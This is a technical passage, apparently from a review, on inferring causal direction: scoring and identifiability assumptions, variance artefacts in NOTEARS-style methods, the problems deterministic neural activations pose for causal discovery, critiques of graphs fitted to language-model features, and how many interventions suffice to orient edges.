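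P(data | model) = average of P(data | parameters) over the prior

Dhir and colleagues proved that two equally flexible models can match on this score for every dataset only if the parameters remain independent under the prior when we use Bayes' rule to convert those of X → Y into those of Y → X, and likewise in the other direction. Otherwise, one arrow scores higher than the other on some datasets.

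The rain example is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that out of 100 mornings, 18 have rain and wet ground, 2 rain and dry ground, 8 wet ground without rain, and 72 neither. Let each of the three probabilities in rain → wet have an independent uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and do the same for wet → rain. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods is

(27 × 75) / (21 × 81) ≈ 1.19

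in favour of rain → wet. The four numbers are the counts of wet, dry, rainy and rainless mornings, each plus one.

More data would hardly strengthen this weak preference, because the ratio levels off at about 1.20 if the proportions stay the same. The preference also has little to do with rain, since these priors always favour the variable with the more uneven yes/no split as the cause. If it rained on half of all mornings and the ground was wet on a quarter, the wrong arrow would score higher. If we replace the uniform priors on P(rain) and P(wet) with ones proportional to p(1 − p), the two models score the same on every dataset.

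Causal direction can be much clearer when the variables are continuous. Dhir and colleagues used a model of the form Y := f(X, noise), with a prior that favours smooth functions but doesn't require the noise to be additive. A smooth curve can double back, so one value of Y may correspond to several separate ranges of X, which helps to show which variable is the cause. On 100 datasets of 1,000 points each, generated from their own models, the estimated error rate was zero. On real pairs of variables the method scored 78.3, against 63.9 for the additive-noise test and 31.1 for LiNGAM. On the collection with additive noise, where the additive-noise test's narrower assumption holds, that test did slightly better, scoring 90.7 against 89.3.

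Because of this flexibility, even unlimited data may not give the right answer. The estimated error rate is reliable only if real datasets resemble those that the prior generates. The approach also adds little when the relation is linear.

### Equal noise variances and the choice of units

Linear Gaussian models become identifiable under another assumption, which Peters and Bühlmann proved sufficient in 2014: all the noise terms have the same variance. For example, take

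X := N(0, 1)

Y := 2X + N(0, 1)

Both noise variances are 1 in the true direction. Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5. In the reverse model, Y's noise variance is its whole variance, 5, and X's is the variance that remains once Y is known, 0.2. Only the true direction satisfies the assumption. With two variables, the test is to take the one with the smaller variance as the cause.

The assumption is false in the opening example, where the noise variances are 1 and 0.36 whichever way the arrow points. Whether it holds also depends on the units, because measuring Y on another scale changes the variance of its noise. It may fail even when the variables share units. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the throws land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

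Some widely used programs rely on this assumption indirectly. Since the number of possible graphs is so large, NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not try them one at a time. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix W and adjusts all the strengths together to minimise

mean squared error in predicting each variable from its parents + λ × sum of the absolute strengths

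subject to the condition

trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, λ sets how heavily the program penalises arrows, and W∘W is the matrix of squared strengths. The exponential of a matrix is a weighted sum of its powers. The diagonal of the kth power is non-zero exactly when some path of k arrows returns to its start, so the condition holds only if there are no cycles. With two variables, strength a from X to Y and strength b from Y to X, the left side equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is about a²b² when a and b are small and is zero only if one of the arrows is missing. The program enforces the condition by penalising violations more and more heavily.

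DAGMA (Bello and colleagues, 2022) uses the logarithm of a determinant instead. In its simplest form for two variables, the penalty is −log(1 − a²b²). Causal Concept Graphs applies DAGMA's approach to the activations of a language model.

Swapping a and b changes neither penalty, so the squared error has to decide the direction. A variable without parents contributes its whole variance to the error, and a variable with parents contributes only its residual variance. With Y := 2X + N(0, 1), first as it stands and then with Y divided by 10, the sums are:

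| | Original Y | Y divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 |
| Y → X | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |

The fit picks the true arrow with the original units and the reverse arrow after the division, although nothing about the system has changed. This happens with any two correlated variables. If r is their correlation, the forward sum minus the backward sum is

r² × (variance of X − variance of Y)

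so least squares always draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. In the opening example both sums are 1.36, and it has no preference.

The preference disappears if the model lets each variable have its own noise variance. The Gaussian likelihood then depends on the product of the noise variances instead of their sum. That product is 1 in both directions (1 × 1 forwards and 5 × 0.2 backwards), and the two products stay equal after any rescaling.

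The same is true of longer chains. The *Supplementary Material to "Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think"* (2024) proves that if the variances increase along a chain, the chain whose arrows point toward increasing variance has a lower squared error than every other graph in its equivalence class. Increasing the scale of the first variable alone can make the fully reversed chain fit better than the true one.

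### Variance ordering in simulated benchmarks

NOTEARS nevertheless performed well in its early tests, which used simulated data. Reisach and colleagues explain that in a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus fresh noise, with random weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Variance therefore tends to increase from causes to effects, so an algorithm that draws arrows from lower-variance variables to higher-variance ones will usually be right.

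They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a larger variance than the one where they start. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that the variances give no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations. They also wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS on the raw data.

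Standardising the data, which gives every variable a variance of 1, removed the advantage. NOTEARS did far worse and no longer found even the right equivalence class. In chains of three variables, sorting by variance found the right direction 97.5% of the time before standardisation and 50.05% after.

Standardised simulated data can still reveal causal direction. The variance a variable inherits from its causes grows along a chain while its own noise stays about the same size, so neighbouring variables are more strongly correlated further down the chain. A rule that points the arrows towards the stronger correlations was right for 73% of standardised three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. That result depends on how the simulations choose their weights, and real systems may not have similar weights. In a real dataset on proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and most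 of the algorithms did about as well as regressions on randomly ordered variables or a graph with no arrows.

Programs that fit neural networks instead of straight lines have a further difficulty. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, using small random neural networks as the equations and adding Gaussian noise. They trained separate networks for each variable with every possible set of parents, then scored every possible graph so that a poor search could not explain any errors. They counted any graph in the right equivalence class as correct, even if some of its arrows pointed the wrong way.

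With 8,000 samples, it recovered 35 of the 90 graphs, only one more than with 2,500, and on average it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong. Datasets that took more samples to solve tended to have weaker correlations. Olko and colleagues estimate that even in sparse graphs of six variables, only about half of their simulated systems keep all the correlations implied by the graph above 0.03. The rest also satisfy faithfulness, but their weakest correlations are easy to mistake for zero.

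They also tested four published neural methods on graphs of ten variables. The methods' F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines the share of drawn edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. More data did not consistently improve the results. Assumptions that identify the graph in theory may therefore be of limited use with realistic amounts of data.

### Orientation by outside knowledge

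People often know which way an arrow points without any statistical test. Night comes before morning, so wet ground in the morning can't have caused rain during the night. Such knowledge can orient edges whose direction the data don't determine, and Meek's rules may then orient others.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, get this knowledge from a language model. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", and then computes its answer from them. Standard versions treat every concept as a direct cause of the answer, so a network that diagnoses lung cancer from smoking and coughing might imply that less coughing would lower the risk of cancer.

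To connect the concepts more sensibly, De Felice and colleagues first run a search algorithm that returns an equivalence class with some lines undirected. A language model with access to relevant documents then orients or deletes each of these lines. They query the model ten times and take the most common answer. They then build the network so that its computation follows the finished graph.

Repeating the question reduces random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Separate answers can also contradict the data. If the algorithm returns A — B — C with no v-structure, the answers A → B and C → B would create one. Deleting a line as spurious is also questionable, because a spurious line is probably due to a hidden common cause, and the search algorithm assumed there were none.

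This kind of knowledge concerns causes in the world. The arrows inside these networks match it only because the designers put them there.

### Whether probabilities can reveal direction at all

Another strategy is to find something that affects X from outside and see whether Y changes with it. The arrow should run from X to Y if Y changes, and from Y to X if it doesn't. Stern and Eva (2025), in *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets*, accept the first inference but show that the second can fail.

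In their example, a terrorist is about to press a button that will probably set off a bomb, and a dog may bite her right hand. The button variable has three values: not pressed, pressed with the right hand and pressed with the left. The chance that she doesn't press it is 3/33 whether or not the dog bites. A bite only changes which hand she is likely to use, swapping the two hands' probabilities of 10/33 and 20/33. The bomb explodes with probability 9/10 if she presses the button with either hand and 1/3 if she doesn't. The probability of an explosion is therefore 28/33 with or without a bite:

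bite → button → explosion

The bite affects the button and the button affects the explosion, yet the bite and the explosion are independent. They remain independent given any value of the button variable.

Now replace the explosion with orders from the terrorist's superior to press the button, and keep all the probabilities the same:

bite → button ← orders

The second arrow is reversed, but the joint distribution is the same. The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, because only the second has a v-structure. Each graph implies only one of the two independences in the data, so both violate faithfulness. Philosophers have proposed weaker conditions than faithfulness that favour graphs without unnecessary arrows, but Stern and Eva show that these conditions allow both graphs. Observing an outside cause of the third variable as well does not always help.

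They discuss several solutions. Knowing the order of events would settle the direction, but then the answer comes from timing rather than from the probabilities. Another option is to allow only variables with two values. If we record only whether the terrorist presses the button, the bite no longer affects that variable, so we can't use the bite to test the variable's effects. Which experiments are informative can therefore depend on how finely we define the variables.

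The argument concerns methods that rely on independences. LiNGAM and additive-noise models also use the form of the equations, and Stern and Eva leave machine-learning work of that kind for later. They also suggest that interventions that completely fix a variable's value may avoid the problem, as they do in this example. If someone prevents the terrorist from pressing the button, the probability of an explosion falls from 28/33 to 1/3 in the first case, but the probability that she received orders stays at 28/33 in the second.

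## Graphical models fitted to network activations

Most of the methods described so far need noise in every variable. The PC algorithm uses this noise to distinguish a cause from a variable that merely tracks it, and LiNGAM and additive-noise models test whether the noise is independent of the predictor. A trained network has no noise after its input, because every activation is an exact function of the values before it. Several groups have fitted graphs to activations anyway, and they chose the direction of the arrows in different ways.

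### What exact functions do to independence tests

Suppose a gauge measures the rainfall X in millimetres, and a switch Y turns on whenever X is at least 1. The switch sets off an alarm Z, which fails one time in ten and never sounds when the switch is off. The true graph is X → Y → Z, with Y = f(X).

Someone who knows the position of the switch (Y) learns nothing more about the alarm (Z) from the rainfall (X), so X and Z are independent given Y, as the graph implies. But someone who knows the rainfall also knows the position of the switch, so Y and Z are independent given X, which the graph does not imply. PC deletes the edge X–Z because of the first independence and the true edge Y–Z because of the second. It returns an edge between rainfall and switch and leaves the alarm unconnected, even though the alarm correlates with both.

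*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes this failure for any function f. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) notes that exact functions always violate faithfulness and lists two ways this happens. The known variables may determine one of the two variables under test, as the rainfall determines the switch, or they may determine another variable that separates the two. For example, if the switch also closes a window that sometimes jams, the alarm and the window are independent given either the switch or the rainfall.

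In the network X → H₁ → H₂ → Y, the input X determines the other three variables, so they are constant given X, and PC finds them independent of one another. H₂ and Y are also constant given H₁, so PC finds them independent of X as well. Even the PC-stable variant keeps at most the undirected edge between X and H₁.

If we leave out the input and record only some of the activations, one feature is seldom an exact function of the others. The remaining variation looks like noise but comes from unrecorded parts of the same activations. These parts usually affect several features at once, which violates PC's assumption that all common causes are recorded.

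Nearly exact relations also cause trouble. Let X have variance 1, let Y be X plus independent noise of variance 0.0001, and let Z be Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Given X, the correlation between Y and Z is only about 0.01, which is easy to mistake for zero. This can arise in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a feature in one layer can be almost a copy of a feature in the layer before.

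Grouping activations into vectors avoids part of the problem. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which a vector is connected to another variable and its components are deterministically related. PC misses the connection when run on the separate components but finds it when run on the vector as a single variable. Treating each layer as one vector would similarly help with deterministic relations inside the layer, but not with those between layers, since each layer's vector still determines the next.

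### Invertible steps and the order of the layers

Exact functions also remove the residuals that LiNGAM and additive-noise models use to infer direction. If H₂ = 2H₁, then H₁ = H₂/2, so each variable predicts the other perfectly.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, note that inserting two linear layers with inverse weight matrices into any network would leave its output unchanged, but the activations between the new layers would be a mixture of the earlier ones. They argue from this that the particular numbers a network computes have no special importance. The example also shows that recordings reveal little about direction, because each set of activations is an exact linear function of the other.

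Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, state that observations can't recover the direction between two variables when one determines the other. That holds for the linear models they study. For nonlinear functions, they cite a method by Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, which assumes that the function carries no information about how the cause is distributed. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X². Values of Y are most concentrated near 0, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, its values would be most common exactly where the function from Y to X is steepest, which would be an unlikely coincidence under that assumption.

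This assumption is doubtful in a trained network. Training adjusts each layer's weights to the activations the layer receives, so the function may well carry information about its input.

Many steps in real networks aren't invertible. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, which erases their original values. The later activation is then a function of the earlier one, but not vice versa. This asymmetry only confirms a direction that the architecture already fixed.

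The order of the layers determines the direction of any arrow between features in different layers, but not which of the possible arrows exist. The PC algorithm would need independence tests to find those arrows, and determinism makes such tests unreliable.

Neither causal direction is correct for two features in the same layer, however strongly they correlate. Features at one token position are all functions of the same activations, so they share all their causes. Within a single pass, no feature can affect another in its layer, even at a different position, because information moves between positions only on the way to the next layer. When a language model writes text, each word it produces becomes part of the next input, so a feature can affect others in its layer in a later pass.

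### Methods built for deterministic relations

Some programs score whole graphs instead of testing independences one by one, but standard scores also have trouble when one variable is an exact function of another. For linear Gaussian models, the BIC includes the logarithm of each variable's noise variance. That variance is zero when one variable determines another, so the score breaks down (*DGES*, causal-learn documentation).

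Li and colleagues designed DGES (Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search) to handle variables that are fully determined by others. It first finds the smallest sets of variables in which one is determined by the others, such as weight, height and body mass index. It then builds a graph by adding and removing one arrow at a time. If the parents of a variable determine either end of a proposed arrow, DGES keeps the arrow even if it finds an independence there. This leaves some unnecessary arrows, so a final step searches exhaustively among the deterministic variables and their neighbours for a sparser graph.

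The exhaustive search does not need faithfulness. Li and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it finds the right equivalence class with enough data if and only if that class is the only sparsest one whose implied independences all hold. The rain alarm fails this condition. The true graph X → Y → Z has two arrows, but so does Y ← X → Z, in which the rainfall sets off the alarm directly. The second graph implies that the switch and the alarm are independent given the rainfall, which is true in these data. The search therefore can't choose between the two graphs by counting arrows, even though they are not equivalent.

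In a wide network, the sparsest graph can be wrong. Suppose two units in the first layer depend on an input X, and two units in the second layer each depend on both units in the first. The true graph has six arrows. A graph with only four arrows, one from X to each unit, also satisfies the condition on independences, because X determines every unit. A search for the sparsest graph would therefore discard all the connections between the two layers.

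Yang and colleagues allow both hidden common causes and exact functions, but only in linear models. They treat each variable as a mixture of independent random sources, and require an effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The sum of two variables with different sources meets this condition, but a fully connected network generally doesn't. Each unit in its first hidden layer mixes all the inputs, so later units contain no new sources.

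### Graphs over the layers of image networks

Three early projects used the order of the layers to set the direction of their arrows, so they did not have to infer it. In the earliest, Harradon and colleagues also ran experiments. They studied image classifiers, including one that detects pedestrians, and trained autoencoders at several depths of each network. Each autoencoder compresses a layer's activations into a small set of feature images and then reconstructs the activations from them. The training objective put most weight on preserving the network's final classification after reconstruction, and it also encouraged sparse, smooth features.

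They then set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1 and recorded the features at later depths. They intervened on features because overwriting raw activations could easily produce combinations that no image would cause. After averaging each feature image to one number and labelling it high or low, they fitted a Bayesian network in which every feature has an arrow to every feature at the next depth. They estimated its probabilities from the recorded runs.

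A feature's influence was measured by comparing the probability of the output when the feature is set to a given value with its probability without intervention. In the pedestrian network, a feature that responds to the outline of a person had an average effect of 0.097, compared with 0.0007 for one that responds to feet.

The random zeroing supports these arrows better than observation alone would, but the fitted probabilities still mix observational and interventional data. If a feature is naturally low on half the images, zeroing it in a tenth of the runs makes it low in 55% of runs, and fewer than a fifth of those low values come from an intervention. The two bins also discard information, so another part of the image may affect both a feature and its supposed effect.

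Harradon and colleagues also drew arrows from the image's class label to the shallowest features. The network never receives the label as an input, so these arrows must describe something outside the network's computation, presumably how the presence of a pedestrian changes a photograph.

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) worked with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and used no interventions. They extracted a few features from each layer with standard methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They divided each feature's range into intervals and drew arrows from each feature to every feature in the next layer. The probabilities are frequencies in the data. For instance, one table gives the share of images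 on which an output feature falls in a given interval, for particular values of the features in the layer before it.

Berthier and colleagues describe these arrows as causal, but their main applications don't depend on the arrows being causal. One is a monitor that flags an input if its combination of feature values has probability zero under the Bayesian network. Another compares the probabilities on new data with those on the training data to detect whether conditions have changed. An exact arrow reversal leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the monitor would still flag the same inputs.

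The monitor needs an accurate distribution, which the assumed graph may not provide. The graph has no arrows into the first layer's features, which implies that they are independent, even though they all come from the same image. Principal component analysis removes correlations between the features but can leave other forms of dependence.

Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, used clusters instead of features. They grouped similar patterns of activity in each layer into "visual words", such as one for the leafy top of a pineapple. They then counted how often each word in an earlier layer appears in the part of the image that feeds into a word in a later layer. Starting from the predicted class and working backwards, the program keeps the earlier words with the highest scores:

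score = number of joint appearances × log(P(earlier word | later word) / P(earlier word))

Suppose an earlier word fills 5% of positions in general but 20% of those beneath "pineapple body". The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. By Bayes' rule, swapping the two words gives the same ratio, so the ratio measures only association, and the direction comes from the order of the layers.

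In one case, a network classified a picture of a pineapple as a swing. The graph connected the error to words for vertical ropes, sand and grass. This is a useful lead, but the network may have detected the grass without using it. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the grass pattern and see whether the answer changes.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, instead tried to learn the direction of arrows between features of the same layer. They wanted to find which concepts interact, and in what order, when a language model reasons through several steps. They used GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets.

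For each question, they averaged the layer 12 activations over all tokens. They trained an SAE with 256 features on these averages and allowed exactly 13 features to be active per question. Both choices affect what a graph can show. Averaging over tokens removes the order in which concepts appear in the text. Because only 13 features can be active, one feature's activity can push another to zero even if the language model doesn't connect them.

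They kept the 64 most frequently active features. Let C be the table of their strengths, with a row for each question and a column for each feature, and let W be a matrix whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The program chooses W to minimise

squared error of C − CW + 0.02 × sum of the absolute strengths + 0.05 × h(W)

The last term penalises cycles. Meherab and colleagues attribute it to DAGMA, but the formula they give, trace(exp(W∘W)) − 64, is the one NOTEARS uses. The fitted graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

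Meherab and colleagues describe the remaining cycle penalties, just above 0.0005, as effectively zero, but penalties of that size don't by themselves guarantee that the evaluated graphs are free of cycles. Two opposite arrows between the same features, each with strength 0.15, would produce about the same penalty, and the evaluation counts any arrow stronger than 0.01.

As in NOTEARS, the squared error determines most of the arrow directions, so they depend on the variances of the features. An SAE feature's variance is partly arbitrary, because multiplying its activations by 10 and dividing its decoder vector by 10 gives the same reconstruction. The paper does not mention standardising the features before the fit. Anyone with the data could test how much the scaling matters by rescaling the features, fitting again and counting the arrows that reverse.

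Meherab and colleagues evaluated the graphs with a Causal Fidelity Score, which they present as a test by intervention. For each feature i, they set its column in C to zero and measured the change in CW, averaged over the features j to which i has an arrow. This can be worked out by hand. The prediction for feature j on one question is a sum that includes Cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ, where Cᵢ is the strength of feature i on that question. Setting feature i to zero removes that term and changes nothing else. The measured effect, Δᵢ, is therefore

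Δᵢ = (total strength of feature i over all questions) × (average strength of its outgoing arrows)

A feature with a total strength of 100 and outgoing arrows of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has an effect of 20. The calculation uses only the recorded strengths and the fitted matrix. Nobody sets anything to zero inside GPT-2 Medium and reruns it, so the result can't show what the language model would do. The calculation also doesn't fully simulate an intervention in the fitted model, because all the other features keep their recorded values and an effect on j does not carry over to the features that j points to.

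The score then compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones:

score = average of min(Δ of central feature / max(Δ of random feature, 0.001), 10)

| Dataset | Arrows | Causal Concept Graph | Ranked by variance | Ranked by strength | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |

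The average effect is 5.65 for the central features chosen from the graph and 1.03 for random features. Meherab and colleagues call this difference "direct evidence that the graph identifies high-causal-reach nodes". But they chose the central features for their outgoing arrows and then measured the effect along those same arrows, so a high score is unsurprising.

Meherab and colleagues also acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing arrows. Such a feature has an effect of zero, so the ratio reaches its cap of 10. If this happened in half the comparisons, and the central features did no better than the random ones in the other half, the score would still be 5.5. The researchers regard their score as a lower bound because of the cap. It is a lower bound on the average ratio, but many of those ratios are large only because the denominator is almost zero. They suggest improving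 the score by drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

The reported random score is 1.032 on all three datasets, although the graphs differ. If half of all features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of the pairs would reach the cap when random features are compared with other random features, so the score should be at least 2.5. The paper says the score is close to 1 "by construction", so it may come from a different calculation.

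None of these scores tests the direction of an arrow. If we reversed every arrow, the central features would be those that had the most incoming arrows before, and the same procedure could give them a high score too. Meherab and colleagues found that the score fell to 4.2 when they dropped the penalty on cycles, and they conclude that the penalty helps to recover a plausible causal order. A simpler explanation for the drop is that, without the penalty, the fitted graph can have arrows both ways between correlated features, which leaves fewer features with no outgoing arrows.

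Their explanation of the differences between datasets is also doubtful. They suggest LogiQA scored highest because its questions have a cleaner deductive structure. But their chart of prompt lengths shows LogiQA prompts with close to zero words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 Medium received only those prompts, its activations can hardly reflect much deduction.

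The graphs can be read more charitably as summaries of how concepts go together in the questions. An arrow from i to j then means that the strength of feature i helps predict the strength of feature j, given j's other parents. The graphs may still be informative in this sense. They are sparse, and Meherab and colleagues report that they are stable across five random seeds. Their shapes also differ between datasets, with several hubs for StrategyQA and longer chains for LogiQA. Meherab and colleagues warn against over-interpretation and list the use of a linear model and a single layer among their limitations.

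Testing for causation would mean removing a feature from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, running the remaining layers and recording what changes. This could show that the feature affects later layers or the answer, but it could not confirm an arrow to another feature in layer 12.

### Separating association from mechanism

Other researchers draw separate graphs for features that occur together and features that may affect one another. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) did this in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, using a biology textbook and Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and other generic patterns, and kept those for biological concepts.

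Their co-occurrence graph joins features of the same layer without arrows. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there passes a threshold. The strength of the link between features a and b is

(sentences with both) / (sentences with a + sentences with b − sentences with both)

If a occurs in 40 sentences, b in 30 and both in 20, the link has strength 20/50 = 0.4. Swapping a and b gives the same value, so link strength is not evidence of direction. Winnicki and colleagues also computed link strengths for paragraphs and chapters, and found that features from the same chapter tended to lie close together in the graph. They credit Clarke and colleagues with building similar same-layer graphs, and Balcells and colleagues with extending them to neighbouring layers.

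Their mechanism graph has arrows from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. They found these arrows using a transcoder, a model that learns to reproduce the step between two layers with only a few active units. For a given sentence, the graph includes an arrow if both features are active and a transcoder unit that connects them is active too. The order of the layers sets the arrow's direction, and the transcoder's weights determine which features are connected. This is better evidence of influence than correlation is, but the transcoder only approximates the network, and an intervention would still have to confirm the effect.

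Arrows between features in the same layer can also represent something other than causation. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train an SAE whose graph has arrows from broad features to specific ones. One requirement is that the parents are usually active whenever the child is. For example, suppose a dog feature is active in 100 passages, and a terrier feature is active in 10 of those and nowhere else. The dog feature is active whenever the terrier feature is, but the terrier feature is active in only a tenth of the dog passages, so the arrow runs from dogs to terriers.

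Observational data can establish this direction because the direction depends only on which feature's cases include the other's. Shen and colleagues point out that co-occurrence can still produce false links, so they compare whole sets of possible parents and require the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. Even a correct arrow would not mean that activating the dog feature activates the terrier feature.

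Some uses of activation data don't require arrows between features. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to explain a network's behaviour well enough to estimate quantities such as its average output. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the main agenda as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. One approach, activation modelling, describes the joint distribution of a network's activations and uses that description to make the estimates.

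The underlying idea is the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a reasonable guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit in the sum is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. The estimator presumes that different parts of the expression are independent until an argument shows otherwise.

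Under this presumption, the estimated average product of two activations that each have mean 0 and variance 1 is 0. Given an argument that their covariance is 0.8, the estimate becomes 0.8. The linear Gaussian models X → Y and Y → X from the previous section both have that covariance, so choosing between them would not improve the estimate.

Describing the distribution can still be hard. Christiano and colleagues studied how to estimate products of jointly normal variables, requiring the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with a given set of simple predictors. They proved that computing a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which no efficient method is known. If someone overwrote one of the two activations, the effect on the other would depend on the causal direction between them. But a researcher with access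 to the network can compute that effect from the network's functions, without inferring the direction from the distribution.

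## How much causal structure interventions can settle

Recordings of the rain alarm could not show whether rainfall sets it off through the switch or directly, because the switch always agreed with the gauge. Turning the switch on by hand on a dry day would settle this. The alarm would sound nine times in ten if the switch controls it, but would stay silent if rainfall controls it directly. Interventions can produce combinations of values that never occur in an undisturbed system. Some reveal more about causal structure than others, and much of the theory concerns which experiments are enough to identify it.

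### One experiment on a chain

Take the chain rain → wet ground → slippery path, with the probabilities for rain and wet ground from the original two-variable example. If the path is slippery with probability 0.75 when the ground is wet and 0.01 when it is dry, it is slippery on about 20% of mornings. Observation leaves three possible graphs, and each predicts a different result if someone hoses the ground:

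| Graph | P(rain) under do(Wet = 1) | P(slippery) under do(Wet = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → wet → slippery | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Rain ← wet → slippery | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Rain ← wet ← slippery | 0.69 | 0.20 |

So one experiment on the middle variable directs both edges. An experiment on rain might direct only one. If the ground responded to artificial rain, the arrow would run from rain to ground, and Meek's first rule would then direct the edge between ground and path. If the ground did not respond, that second edge could still point either way.

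Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) generalized this in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*. An experiment's targets are the variables it sets from outside, and plain observation counts as an experiment with no targets. Given a list of experiments, two DAGs are interventionally Markov equivalent if they can produce exactly the same collections of distributions, with one distribution per experiment.

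To check this for two graphs, delete the arrows into the targets of each experiment. The graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and v-structures to begin with, and the same skeleton after the deletions for every experiment. For the chain, these edges remain:

| Graph | After do(A) | After do(B) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | A–B and B–C | B–C |
| A ← B → C | B–C | A–B and B–C |
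| A ← B ← C | B–C | A–B |

The last column has three different skeletons, so observation plus do(B) distinguishes all three graphs. Observation plus do(A) leaves the last two equivalent.

An experiment therefore reveals the direction of an edge whenever it targets exactly one of the edge's ends. Targeting both ends removes the edge whichever way it points. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (2022) also notes that setting two neighbouring variables at once hides the effect between them.

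For each variable, the theorem requires at least one experiment that does not set it, a condition that observational data always meet. Without such an experiment, even the skeleton can be lost. If every experiment sets X, then X ← Y looks the same as no connection. The proof also assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. This assumption fails when one variable is an exact function of others, although Hauser and Bühlmann conjecture that the result holds without it.

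Their paper also introduced GIES, a search program that scores graphs on observational and interventional data together. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, point out that GIES does not always find the right class, even with unlimited data. Their method first finds the observational class, then uses the interventional data to direct edges within it. They prove that this gives the right answer with unlimited data, and in their tests it ran ten times faster than GIES with similar accuracy.

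### How many experiments are enough

Suppose observation has shown that eight variables form a chain X₁ — X₂ — … — X₈ without v-structures. That leaves eight candidate graphs, one for each possible root (the variable without parents). An experimenter can find the root by repeatedly intervening near the middle:

1. Set X₄. If X₃ and X₅ both respond, X₄ is the root. If only X₅ responds, the root is X₁, X₂ or X₃. If only X₃ responds, the root is somewhere from X₅ to X₈.
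2. In that last case, set X₆. The least helpful result is that only X₅ responds, which leaves X₇ and X₈.
3. Set X₇. If X₈ responds, X₇ is the root. Otherwise X₈ is.

Each step at least halves the number of candidates, so three experiments always suffice. *New metrics and search algorithms for weighted causal DAGs* (2023) describes the procedure as a binary search and notes how much it gains from seeing each result before choosing the next target. Choosing all the targets in advance would require four experiments for this chain. For a chain of 100 variables, the procedure requires 6 experiments, compared with 50 if all the targets are chosen in advance.

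A compromise is to run the experiments in two rounds. In a chain of 100 variables, intervening on every tenth variable takes nine experiments and leaves at most ten candidates for the root, and five more experiments find the root among them. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (2023) proves that with two rounds the number of experiments grows like the square root of the length of the chain. Checking a correct guess takes only one experiment, because, as *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) notes, intervening on the root determines the direction of every edge in a tree.

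Chains are easy because observation leaves few candidate structures. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives how many experiments are needed in the hardest case, where arrows join every pair of variables and there are no v-structures to help. The experiments randomise variables, setting them to values drawn by chance.

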